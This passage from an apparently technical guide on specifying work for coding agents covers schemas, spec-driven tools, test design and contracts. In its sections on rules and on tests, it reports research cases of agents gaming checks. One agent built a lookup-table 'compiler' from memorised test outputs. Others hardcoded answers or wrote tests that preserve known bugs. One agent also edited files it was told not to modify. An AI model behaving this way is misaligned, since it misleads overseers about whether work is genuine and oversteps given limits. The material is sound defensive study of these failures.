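The description specifies details that did not arise for the function, such as the names of the fields and the response to bad input. Software can generate documentation and client programs from it, and can check every response against the schema. The line `uniqueItems: true` makes "each value once" checkable too.

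But the schema can't express the central requirement, that the returned values occur in both lists, so a service that answers `[99]` to every request satisfies the schema. Only the prose in the `summary` and `description` lines states that requirement.

A calculator service in *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) shows how a gap in an interface description can lead to a security flaw. The OpenAPI description defines the input as a string, gives "1 + 2*3" as an example, and lists a response for invalid input without defining what is invalid. One model, Qwen2.5 72B, passed the string to Python's `eval`, which runs any Python expression. The service returned correct results but let strangers run commands on the server. When the prompt included security instructions, the same model wrote a version that accepts only arithmetic.

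### Rules the agent reads and rules that software enforces

The `may_edit` field in the YAML example restricts the agent only if some other program enforces it. Otherwise it is just text that the agent reads, with no more force than "please edit only these two files". *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which a user told an agent "Do NOT modify any existing code". The agent changed core configuration files anyway, and the system failed to start.

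To enforce the field, a team can make every other file read-only before the agent starts. Blocking only the agent's editing tool isn't enough if the agent can also change files through shell commands. A weaker option is a script that checks the changed files afterwards and rejects the work if any are not on the list. The script catches unwanted edits to the code, but it can't undo a command that has already deleted data elsewhere. In either case, the enforcing program needs its own copy of the list, because an agent that can edit the YAML file could add files to the original.

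Software can also enforce a rule while the model is writing, as *TreeCoder* (2025) does by restricting which text the model can produce next. When told to output only code, two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, almost always added explanations. With the restriction in place, they produced usable code in over 30% and 40% of cases respectively. The experiment isolates the effect of enforcing a rule rather than only stating it in the prompt, although larger models seldom need help with so simple an instruction.

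Software can often enforce only part of what a person wants. In *SpecFirst*, one agent must write a specification file before another starts coding. If the file is missing, a program rejects the submission and sends the agent back, up to eight times. The program checks only that the file exists, so a file with wrong or vague contents also passes.

### How Kiro and Spec Kit produce these documents

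Few people write such documents from scratch. In "spec-driven development", an agent drafts them from a short request, and a person is supposed to review them before any code exists.

Kiro produces three files. `requirements.md` contains user stories (who wants what, and why) and acceptance criteria, `design.md` describes the technical architecture, and `tasks.md` divides the work into steps. For a bug, Kiro replaces `requirements.md` with `bugfix.md`, which has entries for current behaviour, expected behaviour and behaviour that must stay unchanged. The last entry prompts people to write down what the agent must not do. Kiro can also optionally check the requirements for inconsistencies, ambiguities and gaps before design begins.

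GitHub's Spec Kit works with many different agents. A project first gets a "constitution", a file of rules for all later work. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), useful ones record the project's scope and domain, the versions of its technologies, its coding standards and the layout of its files. The person then works through a series of commands, which GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduces:

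- `/specify`: the person says what to build and why, and the agent writes the full specification.
- `/plan`: the person gives a technical direction, and the agent writes an implementation plan.
- `/tasks`: the agent breaks the specification and plan into a task list, which it then implements.

Microsoft (2025) shows the templates for the three documents, which sit in a folder inside the project. According to GitHub, each phase produces a Markdown file that becomes input for the next.

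In both tools, the agent makes many of the decisions that end up in the documents. Given "return the elements shared by two lists", it might write that each value appears once, although the person never decided that. The guess is easier to notice in a numbered requirement than in code, but someone still has to read the requirement and know what they want. In Kiro's Quick Spec mode, the agent asks its questions at the start and then runs all three phases without pausing for approval, so a wrong guess can shape the design and the task list before anyone sees it.

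The volume of text makes careful reading less likely. Böckeler (2025) describes in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* how Kiro, when asked to fix a small bug, produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. One story required edge cases to be handled "gracefully" without defining the term. With Spec Kit, the agent researched the existing code and wrote notes on its classes, but later mistook the notes for new requirements and created the classes again. Spec Kit's templates also contain checklists, but Böckeler points out that the agent interprets them itself, so they offer no guarantees.

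Thoughtworks reports mixed results from teams that mostly worked on existing systems. One team found problems earlier after adopting a fixed sequence from specification to review. Others struggled with wordy documents and with instructions that kept growing as people added context. One solution was to move reusable guidance into separate files that the agent loads only when needed. These are practitioner reports, not controlled comparisons, and Böckeler tried versions from September 2025. The reports suggest that the full sequence suits large or risky changes better than a small bug fix.

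### Comparing notations

Vero and colleagues described the same web services to three models from 2024 and early 2025, once in OpenAPI and once in plain text. OpenAPI raised the share of correct programs by 5.8 to 9.6 percentage points.

The two versions may not have recorded the same decisions, though. The OpenAPI descriptions averaged about 420 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the plain text about 280. Punctuation and repeated field names account for some of the difference. But for a mailing-list service, the OpenAPI description had 569 tokens and the plain text 165, so the text may well have left out details that the tests checked.

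Kammakomati and colleagues controlled the content more tightly by generating 602 schemas, converting each into XML, YAML, Python and English, and checking that the versions were equivalent. Six models then had to produce data that obeyed the schema. When the data had to be in JSON, a notation similar to YAML but with more brackets and quotation marks, all six did best when the schema was in English. The largest, Llama 3 70B, succeeded 75.2% of the time with English schemas, 62.8% with JSON, 56.0% with YAML and 24.7% with Python.

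Familiarity explains part of those gaps. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same model reached 70.1% with JSON schemas and 56.2% with Python, narrowing the difference from 38 points to 14. These models are old, and the task was to write data rather than programs. Still, a structured notation did worse than English that stated the same constraints, so a general preference for formal notation is a less convincing explanation of the OpenAPI result.

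McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, tested newer models in a setting closer to agent work. Agents searched files that described a database, then wrote SQL queries. The files were in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation designed to save tokens. Across eleven models, accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. If format had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about half the time (p = 0.484).

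The effect of format varied by model. The gap between the best and worst formats was at most 5.4 points for the three strongest models, but 20.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick, which did best with Markdown. Other weak models did best with YAML. The choice of model mattered more than format, with the strongest group outscoring the open models by 21 points.

Format affected token use more consistently. Agents used the fewest tokens with YAML, 28% more with JSON and 60% more with Markdown. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, yet agents used 38% more tokens with them, partly because some agents didn't know what text to search for in an unfamiliar notation. In the worst case, an agent made 16 searches, compared with three with YAML.

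McMillan also found that format can affect how models interpret an ambiguous question. A question about a customer's state could refer to the home address or to the address used for a purchase. One particular reading was chosen by 72% of models with Markdown but only 33% with YAML. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, handled the ambiguity correctly in every format. McMillan advises adding a rule that settles the question rather than looking for a format that happens to produce the right guess. The experiment used one database design and 100 questions, and the files served as reference material rather than instructions, so it is indirect evidence about specifications.

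### One architecture in five formats

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, tested specifications directly. He designed a task-management service with seven components and 25 routes, a route being an address and method that the service responds to. Its components had to communicate through a shared "event bus" instead of calling each other. He described this architecture in five formats:

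- prose
- Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, with a numbered list of rules
- OpenAPI, added to the diagrams and rules
- C4, a notation that breaks a system down level by level
- interfaces in the programming language TypeScript, with rules about which files may import others

Six models each built the service three times from each version, for 90 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the code from 1 to 10 without being told which format the agent had received.

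| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.83 | 5.75 |
| Mermaid | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| OpenAPI | 8.42 | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.75 | 6.67 | 6.83 |
| TypeScript | 8.42 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 6.83 | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Spread | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1.08 |

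On Sonnet 4.6, the average scores for the five formats differ by at most 0.17 points, while single runs with Mermaid ranged from 7.25 to 9.50. The model used the fewest tokens with prose, at 433,000 per run, compared with 458,000 for OpenAPI and 1,060,000 for Mermaid. GPT-5 scored higher with prose than with three of the four structured formats.

The weaker models mostly did better with structured formats than with prose. Canedo's table shows an exception in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.50 with TypeScript and 5.83 with prose, although he writes that every structured format beat prose on the weaker models. The TypeScript result also produces the largest spread. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's spread would be 1.09 instead of 2.42.

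An automated check, however, gave the same TypeScript runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro full marks for covering the routes and following the architecture, so either the judge or the check missed something important. GPT-5 scored a sample of the runs as a second judge, and its overall scores correlated only moderately with Sonnet's (r = 0.47).

Canedo considers route coverage his strongest evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered 33% of the routes with prose and 100% with TypeScript, a difference he argues is too large to need a statistical test. But 33% over three runs is 25 of a possible 75 routes, which could mean that one run covered every route and the other two covered none. If so, the comparison is between one success in three and three in three, and chance could easily produce that difference.

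The formats may also differ in content. Canedo wrote all five and checked that they matched, but the TypeScript version gives the exact signature of every operation, and the OpenAPI version adds status codes and response schemas. A weaker model might benefit from those details in any notation. The experiment used one system, three runs per combination and a model as the main judge, so it supports only the modest conclusion that format made little difference to the strongest model tested and that structure probably helped the weaker ones.

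Content had a much larger effect than format. In three extra runs, Sonnet 4.6 received the features, routes and data fields but no architecture. Its average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08, a drop of about twenty times the spread between formats. The programs worked and covered every route, but none had an event bus. A drop was almost inevitable, because the judge scored the programs against rules that the agent had never seen. The result confirms that an agent won't arrive at a particular architecture unless someone writes it down.

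### Headings that bring out more detail

Chen and colleagues instead used headings to guide an agent writing a specification. Their agents had to rebuild command-line programs from the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. One agent experimented with the program and described its behaviour in the specification, and a second wrote the code. The specification had six headings: overview, flags (command-line options), input, output format, error patterns and edge cases.

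In a comparison on 50 programs with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of tests passed was 55.9% without a specification, 60.7% with a free-form one, 61.7% with OpenSpec and 62.6% with the six headings. A free-form specification added 4.8 points, and the headings added 1.9 more, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent wrote a new specification for each format, so the documents also differed in content, and any benefit from the headings may come from what they led the agent to investigate.

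No format would have prevented most of the remaining failures. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests. In 52%, the specification was correct and complete but the code didn't follow it. The specification was too imprecise in 26%, left the behaviour out in 10% and described it wrongly in 4%. The other failures came from the test environment.

Structure is therefore useful mainly because it reduces omissions and lets software run checks. A template is worth using if people keep forgetting the same decision, and a schema is worth using if another program needs to read the answer. A team that uses a strong model has little reason to convert a complete paragraph into YAML just to help the agent understand it.

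### When more requirements lower success

A template can also lead people to specify things they don't care about. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how much extra requirements can hurt agents' performance. Agents built a web service from a fixed OpenAPI description with 19 operations. The simplest version of the task named only the web framework, the library that handles requests. Harder versions also prescribed a layered architecture, a particular database, or an object-relational mapper (a library that code uses to read and write database records). The same 291 checks tested the service's behaviour in every version.

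Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half the checks on the simplest version. On the fully specified version, their pass rates were 30 percentage points lower on average. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered pass rates by 19.3 points, requiring the layered architecture by 9.1, and requiring the mappers by less than two. The decline was sometimes uneven. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 78.2% to 27.1%, then rose to 48.0% when the last requirement was added, perhaps because naming the mapper made the intended approach clearer.

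The agents mostly obeyed the extra rules. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, violated constraints caused only 1% of failed runs. In about 71% of them, the program started but behaved incorrectly, often because of faulty database queries. So the agents seem to have understood the longer specification but struggled with the harder program it called for. An agent without those rules can choose simpler storage and avoid many of those errors.

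This also explains why architecture guidance helped in Canedo's experiment and hurt in the one by Dente and colleagues. Canedo's judge rewarded adherence to the architecture, while Dente and colleagues mainly measured whether the service worked. A team that needs PostgreSQL has to say so and should expect to test the data handling more thoroughly. If any storage would do, the template should let people answer "agent's choice", as `order: any` does for the shared elements.

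## Using tests as the specification

A test runs the program and compares the result with what the person expected, so it can check that the program follows the chosen rule for repeated elements. A schema can check only that somebody chose a rule. But an agent that works until its tests pass may stop without having built what the person wanted.

### What an example settles

These three example-based tests, written in Python, each check one particular input. They settle what should happen with repeated elements, order and empty input:

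```python
def test_repeats():
    assert shared([2, 2, 2], [2, 2]) == [2]

def test_any_order():
    assert sorted(shared([5, 4], [4, 5])) == [4, 5]

def test_empty_input():
    assert shared([], [1]) == []
```

A test fails if the condition after `assert` is false. `test_repeats` rejects both [2, 2, 2] and [2, 2], the two ways of keeping repeats. `test_any_order` sorts the result before comparing it, so it accepts [5, 4] as well as [4, 5]. A small detail of the comparison can change what a test specifies: converting the result to a set would also ignore order, but it would remove any repeats before the test could detect them.

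Sorting might mean that order doesn't matter, or only that the writer found sorted lists easier to compare, but the name of this test makes clear which is meant.

The three tests also leave a large hole, because this program passes all of them:

```python
def shared(a, b):
    return list(set(a))
```

It ignores the second list entirely. Each test settles a question that the prose left open, and none includes a value that the function should leave out. An ordinary case catches the fault:

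```python
def test_overlap():
    assert sorted(shared([1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4])) == [2, 3]
```

### A rule tried on many inputs

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every permitted input, and a library generates inputs to try it on. This one uses Hypothesis, a Python library:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

small_lists = st.lists(st.integers(0, 5))

@given(small_lists, small_lists)
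def test_shared(a, b):
    old_a, old_b = a.copy(), b.copy()
    result = shared(a, b)
    # each value appears once
    assert len(result) == len(set(result))
    # nothing extra
    assert all(x in old_a and x in old_b for x in result)
    # nothing missing
    assert all(x in result for x in old_a if x in old_b)
    # the inputs are unchanged
    assert a == old_a and b == old_b
```

By default, Hypothesis tries 100 pairs of lists. Drawing the numbers from only six values makes overlaps and repeats common. When a pair breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a simpler pair that also breaks it. For a program that keeps repeats, it would typically report the lists [0, 0] and [0].

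| Faulty program | First three tests | With `test_overlap` added | Property-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps repeats | caught | caught | caught |
| Ignores the second list | missed | caught | caught |
| Reports an error if the first list is empty | caught | caught | caught |
| Returns the right values but empties the second list | missed | missed | caught |

The property-based test covers more because its writer had to state the general rule. It would still miss a fault that appears only for lists of a thousand elements. Rules are also harder to write than examples. One shortcut is to calculate the expected answer inside the test with a second program, but if the same agent writes both programs from the same misunderstanding, both will produce the same wrong answer and the test will pass.

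### When the person writes the tests

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test first and then just enough code to make it pass. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a series by Thoughtworks staff, describes three ways to do this with an agent. The person can write the tests, review each test the agent writes, or leave everything to the agent. According to the article, the third is by far the most common.

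Tests that a person writes record that person's decisions about what the program should do. If the program passes, its behavior matches those decisions on the tested inputs, though not necessarily what the person would want on inputs they never considered.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an agent system benefits from good tests when repairing real projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 bug reports and similar requests, the system solved 94.3% of the issues when it received the human developers' tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own.

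That comparison favors the human-written tests, because the same tests also decided whether an issue counted as solved. A fairer figure is the system's success rate on issues where every test it wrote was valid, meaning that the test failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. The system solved 93.3% of these issues without seeing the tests used to score it. They may have been easier issues, but the result suggests that whether a test captures the problem matters more than who wrote it.

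Writing tests by hand takes time. Han and colleagues cite a study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft in which test-driven development reduced defects by up to 90% and lengthened development by up to 35%. They hope agents can make up for the extra time by writing the code while people write the tests.

### When the agent writes them alone

An agent that writes both the tests and the program can make the same mistake about the intent in both. If it assumes that "shared elements" includes repeats, it will write a test that expects [2, 2] and a program that returns it, and the passing test will show only that the program matches the agent's own interpretation.

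The Thoughtworks article reports a small experiment with this arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built three pieces of business software, with and without instructions to do test-driven development. A blind ranking of the results by another model, Opus 4.8, showed no clear advantage for the test-driven runs. Those runs used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, although many of these were cheap re-reads of earlier text. In some runs, the tests called the program's own code to calculate the "expected" answer. In another, a test required a total that wrongly added a head count to a sum of dollars. The ranking is weak evidence because three of the five rounds reused the same two comparison programs, but the faulty tests show that writing a test first doesn't make it independent of the code.

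*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) analyzes 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The test files contained more print statements than assertions, so agents seem to use them largely to see what the program is doing.

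Agents can write tests that protect code against later mistakes. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. They then planted small faults in the code, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many made a test fail. The agents' tests caught more faults on average than the human-written ones, partly because the agents wrote more tests. Claude Code typically wrote over seven times as many as the humans had. On large projects, Codex's tests only matched the human-written ones.

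The same researchers examined 675 further runs of Codex and found that 11.1% kept a test with an unsound expected result. In some of these runs, the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it. An agent that writes tests from existing code has little else to check the code against, so its tests may preserve bugs.

Agents' tests can also miss changes in behaviour that the agents introduce. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports a re-run of 30 performance fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. Nearly half of the fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

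### TiCoder: the agent proposes, the person decides

TiCoder, the system that settled the question of repeats by asking a user about a test, first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). It works as follows:

1. The person describes a function, and a model generates many candidate programs and many possible tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
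3. It chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. It asks the person whether that test is right. The person answers yes, no or undefined, where "undefined" means that the function need not handle such an input.
5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and asks about another test if necessary.
6. It returns the remaining programs in ranked order, together with the tests that the person approved.

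To choose a test, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass it (p) and those that fail it (f), then calculates

score = min(p, f) / max(p, f).

Suppose six of ten candidates for the shared-elements task keep repeats and four don't. All ten return [2, 3] for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so a test that expects this output scores 0, and approving it would eliminate no candidates. A test that expects [2, 2] from [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] has six passes and four failures, and scores 0.67. Approving it eliminates four candidates, and rejecting it eliminates six. TiCoder therefore asks about repeats first. A choice that all the candidates share never comes up, just as when comparing two agents' programs.

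*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of the method with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. The researchers had prepared five programs per task, one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was right.

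| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 s | 45.5 |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 84% | 284 s | 28.0 |
| First asks for the correct output of two tests | 64% | 254 s | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced reported load, but neither significantly changed the time.

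Part of the improvement may come from having fewer choices, since correct answers left three or four of the five programs. The researchers had also selected tests that would eliminate one or two programs, so the study shows that good questions help people choose between short programs, but not that TiCoder would find good questions in a large project. The sample is also small, since each participant used each assistant only once.

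People made more mistakes when they had to supply a test's expected output. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, but half of those who had to fill it in wrote 3. Everyone who saw the test with 0 already filled in approved it. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved the test if the model had filled in 3. A wrong answer discards every correct program, so they consider it essential to let people skip a question.

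The researchers also ran TiCoder on two sets of small programming problems, with a correct reference program answering in place of the user. On one set, the success rate of GPT-4-32k rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one yes-or-no question. Putting all of that set's tests in the prompt gave 80.9%. TiCoder could choose from up to 100 candidate programs, while the model could only read the tests in its prompt, not run them, which helps explain why one answer raised the success rate as much as all the tests did. The abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the gains for the seven models in the paper average about 33 points. Real users would gain less because they sometimes answer wrongly.

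### Passing every visible test

An agent can run visible tests while it works, but hidden tests are withheld from it and run afterwards. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares results on the two to measure reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing what it is meant to verify.

Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with a prose specification. The visible tests check single features, while the hidden tests combine them and, according to the researchers, add no requirements of their own. For a database, for example, the visible tests check separately that a query can join tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The measure is

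gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

In about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden test results was about 43 to 48 percentage points.

The gap grew with program size. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, and the body reports 27. The figure in the body is for the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so it doesn't show how a typical gap grows. Size explains little of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines.

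| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorised test inputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |

The memorising "compiler" was a 2,900-line table. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs. Its own "compiler" looked up the stored output for each of those programs and could not compile any others. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but the surrounding search program selected versions by their visible test scores and kept the table.

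### Cheating, inability or too little feedback

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but an agent that tries to build the whole system and fails would also produce one. Several of their results fit that explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps even though they did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common fault was the one in the database, where each feature worked alone but couldn't pass information to the others. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking.

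The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have narrowed the gap if the agents had only lacked feedback about combinations. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but it grew by 25 points for the C compiler and barely moved for several other tasks. This suggests that on those tasks the agents couldn't build the combinations even when they could see the tests. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a program works, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

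A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows how a gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise without cheating. Its developers relied on a well-known suite of over 900 valid C programs, and the compiler passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that call a function with too many arguments. The suite contained no invalid programs, so it had not exposed this fault. Other agents had a median gap of 55 points on this task, but the comparison favours the supervised compiler because half of the hidden tests came from the suite its developers had used.

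*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked individual solutions to programming puzzles for cheating and found that hidden tests detect it imperfectly. Among Claude Code's solutions to 145 clear problems, two honest attempts passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and three solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests with shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general.

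They also found that bad tests are associated with more cheating. On the clear problems, the three agents they tested wrote the expected answers into the program at most 2.1% of the time. On nine other problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers, the agents did so in two to four cases. These numbers are small and come from 2025 models, but they give another reason not to demand exactly [4, 5] when any order would do, because copying the answer may be the easiest way to pass such a test.

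The cause may not be obvious to the person who receives the program, since all the visible tests pass whatever the cause, but it affects what to do next. An agent that lacks the ability needs a smaller task or a stronger model, one that lacks feedback needs better visible tests, and one that cheats needs restrictions.

### Tests derived from contracts

A contract can help an agent find cases it would otherwise forget to test. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote down in plain language what must hold before and after each function runs, marked the conditions that no test covered, and then wrote tests for them. For the shared-elements function, it might list "neither input list changes" as untested and add a test that compares the lists before and after the call.

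The evaluation used 90 past bugs from Google's software. Each agent received the corrected code without its tests and wrote new ones. A bug counted as detected if the new tests passed on the corrected code and at least one failed on the faulty version. In a single run, the agent that wrote contracts detected 41.1% of the bugs and an ordinary agent detected 36.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. With five attempts each, they detected 63.2% and 53.4% (p = 0.035).

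Writing contracts took 38% more tokens. But three runs with contracts used fewer tokens than five without them and still detected 56.6% of the bugs, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

The tests caught the bug in 54.9% of runs when the contract included the condition that the bug violated, and in 19.4% when it didn't. This difference may arise because some bugs are easier both to describe and to catch. Even when the contract included the condition, the agent often failed to test it or tried only trivial inputs.

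The experiment shows that contracts help an agent write tests that would catch an old bug if it returned. It doesn't show that these tests would have caught the bug the first time, because the agent wrote the contracts from code that people had already corrected. An agent that reads faulty code may write the fault into the contract. Tufano and colleagues allow for a person to review the contract before the agent writes tests, but they skipped that step in the experiment.

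### Working rules

The first precaution is to hide some tests from the agent. The person, or a second agent that works only from the specification, can write them before the work starts. They should require only what the specification states. If the agent sees a hidden test's failure message and tries again, that test is no longer hidden, and the next check needs a new one.

The hidden tests should combine features and include inputs the program should reject. For a function that finds the elements two lists share, the inputs [5, 2, 2, 4] and [4, 7, 2] check repeats, order and unshared values at once. For a larger system, the tests should follow sequences that users will perform, such as creating an account, changing its address and placing an order. Some tests of this kind should be visible to the agent, since they can give it feedback it needs.

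The agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests used to judge its work. Han and colleagues prevented their system from editing test folders and instructed it to solve the underlying problem. Three programmers inspected the 800 runs with human-written tests and found seven cases of cheating. Write protection alone wouldn't have stopped the memorising compiler, which only needed to read the tests. In EvilGenie, a program could also open the file of test cases and copy the answers, so the final check should run in an environment without the visible test files.

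Finally, someone should check that the tests can fail. Mutation testing automates this by making small changes to the program, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and counting how many cause a test to fail. A cruder check replaces every function body with one that does nothing. Any test that still passes is checking very little. The Thoughtworks article recommends mutation testing over elaborate instructions about the order in which an agent should write tests and code. Neither check shows whether the expected results are right. The test that required a head count in a sum of dollars could catch many later changes to that total even though its expected value is wrong, so a person still has to read the expected values.

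## Putting contracts and program structure into the specification

The conditions in a property-based test can also go into the function itself as a contract, which the computer checks at every call. A person can attach conditions only to functions they know will exist, so contracts raise the question of whether a specification should describe only what a program does or also how it divides into parts.

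### Obligations for the caller and the function

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) explains the method behind the programming language Eiffel by comparing it to a courier service in Paris. The client must supply a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, since the client gets a fast delivery and the courier doesn't have to handle heavy or unpaid packages.

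In software, the client is the code that calls a function, and the supplier is the function. The precondition states what the caller must guarantee, and the postcondition states what the function guarantees in return. A contract for the shared-elements task could look like this in Python:

```python
def shared(a, b):
    # precondition: both lists contain only integers
    assert all(isinstance(x, int) for x in a + b)
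    old_a, old_b = a.copy(), b.copy()

    result = compute_shared(a, b)   # the agent writes compute_shared

    # postcondition
    assert len(result) == len(set(result))         # each value once
    assert set(result) == set(old_a) & set(old_b)  # nothing extra or missing
    assert a == old_a and b == old_b               # inputs unchanged
    return result
```

The `&` sign gives the values two sets share. If an assertion is false, the program stops and reports the line. A program that keeps repeats fails the first line of the postcondition when called with [2, 2, 2] and [2, 2], and one that empties the second list fails the last line.

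A failed assertion also shows which code to repair. According to Meyer, a failed precondition means a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition means a bug in the function. If a caller passes the text "2" instead of the number 2, an agent that reads the error should fix the caller rather than `compute_shared`.

Meyer opposed "defensive programming", in which every function checks everything again. The extra checks make a program more complex, which creates more places for errors. In his method, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the function's ordinary code, never in both. The contract above doesn't rule out empty lists, so `compute_shared` has to handle them. Adding `assert a and b` to the precondition would instead make every caller responsible for avoiding empty lists. Either choice can work, but the person should make it deliberately.

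A third kind of condition, the class invariant, applies to a whole class of objects. Suppose an object stores two growing lists and the elements they share. Its invariant is that the stored shared elements match the two lists. The invariant may be false while an operation is updating the lists, but every operation that other code can call must leave it true. The same invariant therefore covers operations that an agent adds later, which would otherwise each need their own condition.

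Contracts also limit how far a replacement can depart from the original. In Eiffel, a new version of an inherited function may accept more inputs or guarantee more about its result, but it may not accept fewer inputs or guarantee less. An agent rewriting `shared` could follow the same rule. It could return the values in ascending order, because the old contract left the order open, but it couldn't start rejecting empty lists.

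### What a check adds to a comment

The comment "each value once" and the assertion beside it express the same decision. Without the assertion, a program that returns [2, 2, 2] keeps running, and the wrong list may reach a report or database before anyone notices.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studies programs that call a language model as one of their steps. It ranks conditions by what it takes to break them, and the ranking also suits coding agents. A condition stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or reads injected text that contradicts it. A condition checked in code fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest conditions are those the program cannot break, such as a ban on changing files that are read-only.

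Assertions catch errors only when they run. Eiffel lets developers choose how much to check for each class, and by default it checks only preconditions. With checking off, assertions are just "standardized comments", according to Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software*. Python also skips all `assert` statements when started with the `-O` option. Teams may turn assertions off to save computation. The postcondition above, for example, takes roughly as much computation as the function it checks.

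An agent that can edit the contract can also delete the line that fails, so contracts need the same protection as tests. A postcondition runs too late to prevent an irreversible action, such as deleting the wrong files, so the conditions for such actions belong in the precondition. Even a precondition may not prevent the mistake if several processes run at once, because another process may change the program's state between the check and the action.

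Contracts can also help as plain instructions. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding preconditions and postconditions to the prompt improved models' first attempts at writing classes, particularly for weaker models. The paper also warns that an incorrect contract written by a model will mislead whichever model writes the code.

### Contracts written by models

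Few programmers write contracts, so researchers have tried getting language models to write them from comments and documentation. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on 525 bugs, involving 840 functions, from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. For each function, GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, each wrote ten postconditions from the comments alone and ten more from the comments and the faulty code together.

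A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the corrected code and failed at least one on the faulty code. In one example, a text-wrapping function produced some lines longer than the maximum width given in its documentation. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed that width, which caught the bug.

Together, the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12.2%. Lahiri reports this as one in eight, but the figure combines results from both models and both prompts. GPT-4's best result on its own was 47 bugs, or 9%.

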